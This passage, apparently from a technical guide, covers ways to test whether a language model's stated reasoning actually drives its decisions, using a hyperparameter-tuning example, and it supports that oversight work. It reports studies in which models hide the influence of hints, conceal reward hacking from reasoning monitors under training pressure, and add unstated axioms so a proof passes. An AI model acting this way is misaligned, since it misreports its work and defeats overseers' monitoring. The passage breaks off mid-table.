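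The effect is weaker in larger models. In similar tests, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Garcia also stopped Qwen2.5-3B after the first step of its own reasoning and had it answer immediately. At that point it had the correct answer to fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually solved, so the effect does not show that the reasoning was useless when the model wrote it.

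The original reason in the running example ends with "so I will try 0.006 with batch size 32". If a developer changed 0.006 to 0.02, the model would probably return 0.02, but this would only show that it can copy a number. To test whether the reasoning determines the decision, the developer has to edit the argument itself and make sure the remaining text doesn't reveal the decision. Garcia recommends three controls: testing the model with no reasoning, recording where the answer appears, and editing every part of the reasoning rather than just one.

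Deleting sentences has a different weakness: reasoning often repeats itself. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, GPT-5.4 explains in several ways that "very, very slow" is a negative review. Removing one of these explanations leaves the others, and the review is still in the prompt. If just two sentences are each enough to settle the answer, deleting either one changes nothing and necessity is zero. GPT-5.4's step necessity of 0.1% therefore doesn't imply a thousand independent routes to the answer, as Basu and Chakraborty claim it would in their reply to this objection.

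Unreadable replies can cause the opposite error. Basu and Chakraborty report a step necessity of 88% for o4-mini on film reviews and take it as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they gave the model the review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it returned the original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about 50% of the time. More likely, many of these replies were empty or were misread by the program that extracted the answers, which would also inflate the 88%. The researchers had already found one such fault in the program in a test of sorting news stories by topic, and fixing it lowered Claude Opus's step necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

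### Whether ignoring a false edit is a fault

In one CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. The edit changes the 4 in the trace to 7, so a model that follows the trace should answer 14. But the code is still in the prompt, and a model that answers 8 has the program's output right.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the record. A model should change its decision when a doctor corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist, but it should ignore text altered by an attacker or a faulty data source. The result is harder to interpret for an auditor who wants to know what produced the original decision. The model may normally rely on its trace and depart from it only when the trace conflicts with the code. In that case, a test with false edits would understate how much the model depends on its own, accurate traces.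 This may be true of the large models that improved on AVeriTeC once the prompt told them to trust the edited checklist.

It would help to know whether the model detected the conflict, which *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests. The researchers inserted flawed reasoning at the start of the thinking of twelve open reasoning models. If a model then changed its position, they counted the output as consistent only if it identified the flaw. They judged 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, mostly because of unexplained switches between the reasoning and the answer. However, to count an output as faithful, their formula also requires the inserted reasoning to change the model's position in some way. A model that explicitly rejected the flawed reasoning and returned to its first answer would apparently still fail, even though a reader could follow what had happened.

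Automatic graders also draw this distinction unreliably. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that reached the right answer into those that openly corrected the altered step and those that silently passed over it. The share it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the grading prompt. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed almost perfectly, so an auditor should read at least some of these cases.

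Accurate decisions do not show that the recorded reasons determined them, so this still has to be tested. Han and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found a similar result with a different measure. They mapped which earlier steps each step logically needs, then estimated how much the model's predictions depended on anything else in the preceding text. Answers with more of this other dependence tended to be more uncertain, but were not consistently more likely to be wrong.

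### Models that think before they write the record

Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so all twelve models wrote the structure and the decision directly. Models that reason first might use a checklist more carefully, or they might reach the decision before starting it.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to reason makes it less likely to follow a bad step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained this way, went wrong after 3% to 17% of Jia and Mu's alterations, depending on the question set. The range for Llama-3.1-8B was 12% to 66%. Both models are small, and they differ in other ways besides their training.

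The test is also difficult to run in practice. If the developer places an edited record at the start of the reply, the model may continue from it without the thinking it would normally do first, in which case the test measures a different system from the one in use. Commercial providers often restrict the access needed to edit the thinking itself. Han and colleagues report that some closed models verify their reasoning with a signature, which makes direct edits difficult. When the researchers instead supplied the altered reasoning in a conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

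### A protocol for the running example

No fixed rule turns a tuning record into a learning rate, so the developer has to make edits with clear consequences. The five-field record from the section on output formats is a convenient example. The options were A (learning rate 0.006, batch size 32), B (0.015 and 32) and C (0.01 and 64), and the model chose B. Its diagnosis was that the best learning rate at batch size 32 was probably above 0.003, and that the effect of batch size was unknown.

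That diagnosis doesn't favour any of the three options, but a small edit can make it favour A or B. Saying that the best rate is "probably between 0.003 and 0.01" points to A, and saying that it is "probably above 0.01" points to B. Both versions are consistent with the four trials, which show only that 0.01 beat 0.003 at this batch size. The model therefore has no factual reason to reject either edit, which avoids most of the trouble with false edits. Both versions mention 0.01, option C's learning rate, but neither contains the rate of the option it points to, so the model can't reach the intended answer by copying a number.

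The test then runs as follows:

1. Show the edited records, without the decision, to two people who don't know what the test is for. Keep an edit only if both pick the intended option.
2. Cut the record just before the "decision" field. Place it at the start of the model's reply, with the original prompt above it, and collect 20 decisions at the sampling settings the real system uses.
3. Do the same with the unedited record, with a version that rewords the diagnosis but keeps its meaning, and with a version that has no evidence or diagnosis.
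4. Vary the order and letters of the options between runs, in case the model favours a position or a letter.
5. Count unreadable replies separately, and never as changed decisions.

Suppose that the developer gets these invented results, with the letters converted back to the original options:

| Version of the record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Diagnosis reworded, same meaning | 4 | 14 | 2 |
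| Best rate "probably between 0.003 and 0.01" | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Best rate "probably above 0.01" | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| No evidence or diagnosis | 3 | 14 | 3 |

The effect of the diagnosis is the difference between the two opposite edits:

effect = P(A | between 0.003 and 0.01) − P(A | above 0.01) = 13/20 − 2/20 = 0.55

This is far more than chance would produce (p < 0.001 by Fisher's exact test), and rewording alone made almost no difference. A person who corrects the diagnosis can therefore expect the decision to change.

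But the model also chose B in 14 of 20 runs without any evidence or diagnosis. Although an edited diagnosis can change the model's choice, the model didn't need the original diagnosis to choose B, so the developer shouldn't present that diagnosis as the reason for trying 0.015.

The evidence and diagnosis could still have influenced the decision earlier by shaping the list of options, which stayed the same in every version. To check this, the developer can cut the record right after the diagnosis and let the model write new options and a decision. The settings will then vary freely, and the developer can compare them using the distance measure from the role-swap test.

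A further run can include a deliberately false edit, such as a finding that 0.003 scored higher than 0.01. This run needs an optional "correction" field before the decision, because a model that can write only a letter can't object. The developer should count separately how often the model follows the false finding, openly corrects it, or ignores it without comment. If the model ignores most false findings without comment, a wrong statement in the log may not have affected the decision beside it, so an auditor can't assume that it explains a bad trial.

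The steps above test only one record. The developer should repeat them on 20 or more records from different searches, including early trials with little history and late ones with a lot, because the model may rely on its reasons in some situations and not in others. With 20 records, five versions of each and 20 decisions per version, the test requires 2,000 short replies, which for most systems will cost less than a few training runs.

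## Testing what the stated reasons leave out

An editing test can show that the text of a record affects the decision, but it can't reveal an influence that the text never mentions.

An *influence test* checks for these omissions. It extends the role-swap test to anything in the prompt that might sway the model. The developer first runs the prompt repeatedly with and without that detail to see whether the decisions change. If they do, the developer counts how many of the affected replies name the detail among their reasons. The developer has to compare the decisions first because the stated reasons don't need to mention a detail that had no effect.

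### Planted hints

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with a hint added to the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)", or had the user suggest a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the hint, then argued for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points.

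In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the method is still in use.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a recent version of this test. It adds a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to two-option questions, so a changed answer must move either towards the hint or away from it. On general-knowledge questions, one set of six hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time and another set 16%. When the answer didn't change, the hint had no visible effect, and a chain of thought that claimed to rely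 on it would be wrong.

The reasons can therefore fail by omitting a real influence or by claiming a false one. Hase and Potts have a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judge whether the hint changed the answer. They combine its successes into one score:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. If a model claimed to follow every hint, a monitor that believed it would have a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the geometric mean of the two (G-mean) would be 0. Hase and Potts also run the monitor with the answer but without the reasoning. The difference between the monitor's scores with and without the reasoning measures what the reasoning adds. It can be negative on individual questions, because some reasoning misleads the monitor.

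### Answers that would have happened anyway

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) objects to existing tests because the outcome that a hint favours may occur without the hint having caused it. Suppose a model picks B in 40% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with a hint that favours B, and names the hint in 40% of its B answers in the hinted runs. A simple count would treat the other 60% as omissions. But half of the B answers might have occurred without the hint, and the reasons given for those would have had no influence from the hint to disclose.

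*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Let X = 1 if the influence is present, Y = 1 if the model makes the decision that the influence favours, and Z = 1 if the monitor attributes the decision to it. The smallest share of those decisions that the influence can have caused is

R = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / P(Y=1 | X=1)

and the score is

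min( P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R, 1 )

In the example, R = (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5. If the monitor flags exactly the answers that name the hint, the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is much better than the simple count.

This score compares only totals, so it doesn't show whether the model mentioned the hint in the answers the hint changed. A model that mentioned it only where it made no difference could also get 0.8, and a monitor that flagged every reply would get 1. The developer also needs the rate of false claims.

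With only a few runs per question, answers to some questions will vary by chance in a way that looks as if the hint worked. Selecting those questions and then scoring the same runs would count noise as hidden influence. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, OpenAI's Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code that makes such estimates more robust using "cross-fit filtering". Cross-fitting usually selects cases with one half of the runs, scores them with the other half, and then swaps the halves. A developer can do this with tuning records by running each prompt twice as many times.

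### Influences that nobody planted

A planted hint is artificial, and models might disclose ordinary influences more reliably. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested this with pairs of questions such as "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is B bigger than A?". Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. Such contradictions occurred in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The Claude result is much more reassuring than the same model's hint results, but reversed questions can expose only influences that produce a contradiction.

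In a later paper, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search. A language model first suggests features of the input that might affect the decision. The method then creates versions of each input that differ in one feature and compares the decisions. It reports features that have a statistically significant effect but are rarely cited in the reasoning as grounds for the decision. In one example, a feature influenced Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals without being cited in its chain of thought.

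The same search would suit a tuning prompt, where the features to test might include the order of the trials, the name of the dataset or the number of decimal places. The developer would have to correct for the number of features tested, because with 40 features that have no effect and the usual 5% threshold, about two would look influential by chance.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also tests explanations of everyday behaviour by changing the input. In one case, the model's chain of thought attributed a choice to fame ("Phineas and Ferb was a big hit"), which the researchers list as an unfaithful explanation. In others, the chain of thought made no false claim but left out so much of the decision that a reader could not have predicted the action from it. For Qwen3-8B, tools that inspect the model's internal activity did not improve explanations of its behaviour over reading the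 transcript alone, so an auditor can't yet rely on them to fill the gaps.

### Stored notes and current models

One of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations resembles the memory part of a structured decision prompt. It adds stored information about the user that can sway a recommendation, and a monitor checks the chain of thought for signs of that influence. A tuner's memory block can contain similar material, such as the note "the team prefers batch size 64" left over from an earlier project. The note might affect the next decision even though the model's stated reason mentions only past trials.

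Results from older models may be too optimistic for new ones. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Google describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. These tests mostly concern misbehaviour, so they don't give an omission rate for tuning. But because monitorability can fall from one model to the next, a developer should repeat an influence test after changing models.

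Changing how a model generates text does not necessarily make it harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used OpenAI's public evaluations to compare the monitorability of two Google models, DiffusionGemma and the corresponding Gemma. The results were similar, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought on every evaluation.

### Inaccurate reasons that still predict

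A stated reason can misdescribe how the model reached a decision and still help someone predict what the model will do. Suppose a tuner chooses batch size 32 because an example in the prompt uses it, but its stated reason is always "smaller batches generalise better". Someone who reads that reason will expect another small batch next time, and will be right until someone edits the example.

Li and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence of faithfulness and monitorability. They also stress that their failure to isolate a mechanism in the authority-hint experiment doesn't show the reasoning was unfaithful, since the mechanism may be spread across the network.

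They propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should state which property it concerns and what material they examined. Each step in the argument should carry a label: supported, unsupported or assumed. For a tuner, such a statement might read:

```
Claim: the stated reasons help predict whether the next batch size
       will be larger.
Material: the visible records only.
Reasons improve predictions on new cases: supported, 60 trials.
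Reasons describe what caused the choice: not tested.
The prompt will keep its present form: assumed.
```

The last line is easy to forget. In the case above, the reason stops being useful when the prompt's example changes, and a reader could not tell this from the record.

### Models that reported their own decision weights

The best favourable evidence comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini artificial preferences, then checked whether the models could describe them. They chose the preferences at random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense.

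They invented 100 characters, each making one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat, and every pair of flats differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and +100. The character always chose the option o with the higher total

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights.

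The researchers next had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. They could not see any of their choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

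| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the first row, which is a control, the original models' reports barely matched the learned weights, so general knowledge of what people like in a flat doesn't explain the result in the second row. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They found that this training also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

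So models can have some access to what drives their choices, and developers can improve it. The reports were still rough. The reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used at a correlation of 0.54, and about 56% at 0.75, so an individual weight could be far off. The models were also describing a stable preference on request, which is easier to check than a reason for choosing 0.006 on trial 5.

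A developer could adapt the test by showing the tuner many pairs of candidate settings that differ in run time, distance from the best trial and similarity to earlier failures. The developer would use the tuner's choices to estimate how much weight it gives each attribute, and ask the tuner for its own estimates in separate calls. Three attributes give too few weights for a meaningful correlation (Plunkett and colleagues used 500), so the developer would need several tuning tasks. The final training step is harder to copy because it needs correct weights to learn from, and nobody has those for an ordinary tuner.

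### Asking what would have changed the decision

Another way to check a model's explanation is to ask the model what change in the input would have led to a different decision, and then make that change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models this way on six sets of questions. In one example, Llama correctly calculated that a parcel of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first amount from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and Llama answered 26.

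Models usually produced a revision, and most revisions led to the intended answer. But on school maths problems, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the task also requires solving a problem backwards, and a model might fail at that even if it understood its own method.

The researchers also found that keeping the earlier conversation in the prompt affected the test results. When predicting people's incomes from census data, Llama-3.3-70B gave the intended answer to 67% of its revised cases if the prompt contained only the new text, and to 99% if it also contained the model's earlier answer and the request for a revision. The higher figure probably reflects the model following the target stated in the request. A developer who asks a tuner "What result in trial 4 would have made you choose 0.002?" should therefore test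 the reply in a fresh prompt.

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models playing poker, is the closest parallel to a repeated decision with a fixed record. Before each move, the model writes a short explanation and a JSON record with its action, labels for its view of the situation and pointers to evidence. A program separately calculates facts such as the chance of winning and how much the model must bet to stay in, relative to the pot. A rule-based checker and a language model then compare the explanation with the move and those facts.

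Before the shared cards appeared, most explanations were consistent with both. Afterwards, when the decisions were more complex, the checkers classed a larger share of explanations as rationalised across the models overall. This category includes contradictions, implausible justifications and failures to mention a belief relevant to the move.

TriEx calls the consistent explanations faithful, but a model could choose a move for another reason and then write an explanation that fits the odds. The result is therefore better evidence about errors in the log than about why the model chose its moves. It is still a useful warning for tuning, because an auditor who samples only the early, simple trials could overestimate how reliable the log is. TriEx also found that different language models agreed more reliably when they sorted or ranked explanations than when they gave them absolute scores, so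 an automatic check should sort explanations into categories.

### How training changes what the record mentions

A Google training run shows how a log can look cleaner while the behaviour gets worse. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company analysed a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (gaming the score) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

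| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run that computed the penalty without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

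The effect may depend on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI also accidentally graded chains of thought while training some models and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts the evidence and estimates that it removes 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

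*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that training a model to write short reasoning may also remove information a monitor needs while keeping what the task needs. In the paper's experiments, training directly for monitorability substantially restored it in models that had lost it in this or other ways.

Hase and Potts also used training to reduce omissions. Their method has the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning to state the influence of a hint, then trains it to prefer the rewritten version. This raised the monitor's score by 35 points and worked better than explaining the test to the model in the prompt. Larger models were no more faithful before training, though they improved more. But the improvement did not extend to hints *against* an answer, and it improved a monitor's predictions of answers to other related questions by only 2 points. A tuner trained to disclose "the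 team prefers 64" might therefore still omit "the team dislikes 64".

Developers can create a milder version of this pressure without training a model. If a program rejects every reply containing an admission of guessing and prompts the model again, the log will contain fewer admissions, but the model may be guessing as often as before. The program should save the rejected replies.

### When the reasoning is hidden

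The record is often only the last part of what a model writes. Li and colleagues distinguish between the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a processed version of that reasoning, and the explanation shown to the user. A provider's summary may remove hesitation, backtracking and corrections, or make the argument seem more coherent than it was. A short reason written for a reader may leave out more.

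Many developers can't see the raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the providers whose interfaces can summarise or omit it, and OpenAI returns only summaries. Providers have a reason to withhold the full text, since competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outside reviewers access to the raw reasoning, because people without access can't check the published claims about it.

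Even full access to a model's visible reasoning may become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The influence test still works in these conditions, because comparing decisions takes only the prompts and replies. If a note in the memory changes the batch size and the record doesn't mention it, the record is incomplete. But the developer can no longer conclude that the model concealed the note, because the hidden reasoning may have discussed it.

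### Testing the four parts of the running example

The developer starts from the original tuning prompt, with the expert role, the accuracy goal and four past trials. Each test changes one part and names in advance the decision that the change should favour:

- **Role:** use the budget manager from the role-swap test.
- **Goal:** add "each run must finish within 2 hours".
- **Memory:** add a saved note, "The team usually uses batch size 64."
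- **Output format:** add an example value, so that the learning-rate field reads "a number from 0.0001 to 0.1, such as 0.02".

Suppose that 40 runs of each version gave these invented results:

| Part changed | Decision it should favour | Original prompt | Changed prompt | Of these, reasons naming the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Batch size 64 or more | 2 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 15 of 26 |
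| Goal | Batch size 64 or more | 2 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 21 of 22 |
| Memory | Batch size 64 | 2 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 4 of 18 |
| Output format | Learning rate above 0.01 | 6 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 20 |

All four shifts are statistically significant (p < 0.01, Fisher's exact test). Because each version has the same number of runs, the score from the looped-model paper simplifies to the number of reasons naming the influence divided by the increase in the number of runs ending in the favoured decision, capped at 1. The score is 15/24 = 0.63 for the role, 1 for the goal, 4/16 = 0.25 for the memory note and 0 for the example value.

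The time limit is a sensible influence, and it is disclosed in the records. A reason that cites speed can count as disclosing the role, even without the word "manager". Two people should agree beforehand on what counts as naming an influence. Merely repeating the influence's content shouldn't count, so "the team usually uses 64, but I will follow the trials" is not an admission of following the note.

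The example value's influence is the most worrying result, because the developer probably meant the value only to illustrate the notation, and no reader of the log would suspect it. The simplest remedy is to delete it. The developer can also delete the note, or turn it into an explicit constraint that the reasons can cite. A new field for "other influences on this choice" might help, but the developer would have to repeat the test to find out.

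The developer should also test whether the past trials the model cites actually influenced its choice. The model originally cited trial 4, where a learning rate of 0.003 scored 82%, as a sign that the best value is higher. The developer can change that score to 86%, which makes trial 4 the best so far. A model that uses the trial should now move towards 0.003 or below it. If it still proposes 0.006 about as often, trial 4 probably had little to do with the original choice, even though the model cited it. Removing the trial would be less informative, because the first three results already suggest trying a lower learning rate and 0.006 would remain reasonable.

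Some influences aren't in the prompt, such as the training scripts that may have made 0.006 a familiar value. The developer can't remove these influences but can disguise the numbers, for example by dividing every learning rate, including the limits of the range, by 0.00037 and calling the result "setting A". The program would convert the replies back before comparing them with the originals. If the proposals then spread out or move, the familiar numbers or the name "learning rate" probably played a part that the recorded argument about trials 3 and 4 left out. The unfamiliar scale might also make the trials harder for the model to compare, so the developer should try two or three scales before drawing that conclusion.

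## Computing the decision from the record in code

If tests show that the model's recorded reasons don't control its decision, the developer can have an ordinary program make the decision instead. The model still fills in a structured record, such as a checklist or a table of scores, and the program applies a fixed rule to it. Anyone with the record and the rule can then recompute the decision.

### A scoring table for the running example

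In the five-field record, the model listed three options and named the one it wanted. Suppose the developer instead has it score each option from 0 to 10 on three criteria and publishes a weight for each criterion. The program then computes

total = 0.5 × likely gain in accuracy + 0.3 × information for later runs + 0.2 × short run time

and runs the option with the highest total. With invented scores, the result is:

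| Option | Gain | Information | Run time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: learning rate 0.006, batch size 32 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 4.9 |
| B: 0.015 and 32 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 5.8 |
| C: 0.01 and 64 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 1.5 + 2.7 + 1.4 = 5.6 |

The program picks B. If a reviewer thinks B would reveal less than the model predicted and lowers B's information score from 6 to 5, B's total falls to 5.5 and the program picks C. The reviewer can calculate the effect of this change, whereas the editing test needed repeated runs to find the effect of changing the diagnosis.

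It also shows how close the decision was. B leads by only 0.2, so if the model's scores vary by a point between identical prompts, the choice is partly luck. The developer can average the scores over several calls and log the margin.

If the model adds up the scores itself, its overall verdict might not follow from them. *Schematic adherence* is the share of variation in a model's overall verdicts that a formula fitted to its scores on separate criteria explains (R²). *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, but at 0.10 a reader can infer very little about the verdict from the criterion scores.

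### What the tool experiment shows

Somov and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on their four tasks. The model filled in its checklist, query or trace as before, but was told to pass this structure to an external function that computed the decision, instead of working it out itself. For the chemistry answers, for example, the model sent a list of True and False values and the function counted the True ones.

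The gap measure, which captures decisions that match the structure at first but not after an edit, fell below 3 points in most combinations of eight models and four tasks. The exceptions were small models. On the chemistry task, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B had a gap of 18. The smallest Llama model failed on the program traces. Falcon's gap was also 18 points in the main results, so the function may not have helped it.

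The size of the improvement is less certain, because Somov and colleagues report Qwen3-8B's original gap on fact-checking as 63 points in this experiment but 41 in their main results. As with the table queries, a small gap can also mean that few decisions matched the structure.

Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from models' difficulty in working out the decision, although they think the larger models bypassed the program traces. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because an external function prevents a model both from making counting mistakes and from ignoring the checklist and answering from the original input. The model only has to copy the structure into the function call, so the result mainly shows that most of the models can do that.

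A developer can remove even that step by having the program read the saved record directly and compute the decision from it. The decision then follows from the record by design, even with a small model. How the model arrived at the entries in the record is still unexplained.

### Entries chosen to suit an answer

Suppose the model favours 0.006 because it is a familiar value. If it gives option A an 8 for likely gain instead of a 6, A's total rises to 5.9 and A wins. The record would still look orderly, and the program would have applied the rule correctly.

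In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this kind of fitting in logic problems. A model translated English premises into formal axioms and then wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

In one version, the model had to fix its axioms before starting the proof, but GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers analysed 105 of these cases further and found that in 59 of them GPT-5 had stated the conclusion as an axiom. Comparing the two stages exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never made them, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, which the comparison can't detect. In one case, it wrote that a certain reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", adopted that reading and proved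 the theorem.

The models didn't usually do this. When they wrote the axioms and the proof in one pass, they mostly reported failure rather than force a proof, even when the prompt pushed them towards a particular answer. GPT-5's additions also tended to come after failed attempts. A tuning program should therefore save the first set of scores and not send the totals back for revision, because the model could then adjust the scores to make its preferred option win.

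The developer can also give auditors the weights but leave them out of the prompt, and use a separate call to score each criterion. These measures make it harder for a model to fit its scores to a preferred option, though it can still favour that option on every criterion.

An influence test can show what changes the scores. Suppose that adding the note "The team usually uses batch size 64" raises option C's average score for likely gain from 3 to 4. C's total then rises from 5.6 to 6.1, putting it ahead of B. Because the rule is known, the developer can trace how the note changed the decision, even if the model never mentions the note.

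The scores can also depend on how the scale is numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on scoring scales while keeping the description of each level, then converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the reversed scores agreed with the originals no better than a repeat run did, and the change affected every model to some degree. A tuner's scores need the same check, since a shift of one point can decide the outcome of a run.

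### Graphs, checkable traces and criteria tables

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four small models to write their reasoning as a graph that a program can execute. For arithmetic, each node is either a number or an operation on earlier nodes, and the value of the last node is the answer. For logic problems, the graph is a proof. The models first learned from example graphs, then from rewards for valid and correct ones. These are average scores over the four models:

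| Task | Text reasoning, learned from examples | Text reasoning, learned from rewards | Graphs, learned from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with redefined operators (GSM8k+) | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| Generated arithmetic problems (iGSM) | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| Logical proofs (ProofWriter) | 48% | 10% | 61% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 40% | 61% | 19% |

Neither text method had both kinds of training, so the gains may not come entirely from the graph format. Adding the rewards to training on example graphs raised the score from 47% to 59% on iGSM and from 48% to 61% on ProofWriter. Qwen3-4B also wrote less with graphs, averaging 233 tokens on iGSM, compared with 1,423 for text reasoning learned from rewards.

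A separate experiment shows why the program should ignore any answer the model writes after the graph. For GSM8k+, the researchers changed the meaning of plus, minus, times and divide in each problem so that memorised answers would be wrong. Executing Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer 44% of the time, but the answer the model wrote after the graph was right only 0.2% of the time. In 42% of cases, the written answer matched the solution to the original problem, apparently because the model had recalled it.

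Executing a graph doesn't show that it represents the problem. On GSM8k+, 72% to 87% of the failures came from wrong operations or formulas. Senatorov and colleagues required the example graphs for arithmetic to end in an operation, so that a graph couldn't just state the answer in its last node. A graph could still meet that requirement while only stating the answer, for example by ending in "14 + 0".

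In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates ordinary written reasoning into a formal language in which every step lists its premises. A program checks the calculations, the order of the steps and any constraints it can evaluate, while another call to a language model judges the rest. If a check fails, the original model gets an error report and tries again, up to five times.

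With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, success on 300 robot-planning tasks rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Accuracy on questions about family relationships rose from 36% to 70%, but a simpler method that only prompts the model to check itself reached 70.3%. The program could check only 2.8% of the calculation steps on the family questions, compared with 80.7% on AIME.

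The checker is useful but makes mistakes. In a separate test on school maths, it accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. It also depends on an accurate translation. A separate call extracts the problem's constraints before the translator sees the reasoning, so the translator is less likely to drop a constraint that the reasoning violates. A tuning system could similarly take its constraints straight from the goal block. Even a perfect checker would show only that an argument is valid, not that the argument produced the decision.

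The published method most similar to the scoring table is question-option-criteria, which Jansen and Pehlke (2025) automate in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*. Language models playing different stakeholders propose the options and criteria, weight the criteria and score the options, and a weighted sum determines the choice. Because the models set the weights as well as the scores, there is even more room to fit the numbers to a decision already made.

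Jansen and Pehlke compared the results with 102 investment votes by an online organisation whose members decide on spending together. They also calculated a cost, with 10 points for approving a proposal the members had rejected and 1 for rejecting one they had approved. The last two rows below are simple baselines calculated from their figures:

| Decision maker | Agreement with members | Cost |
|---|---|---|
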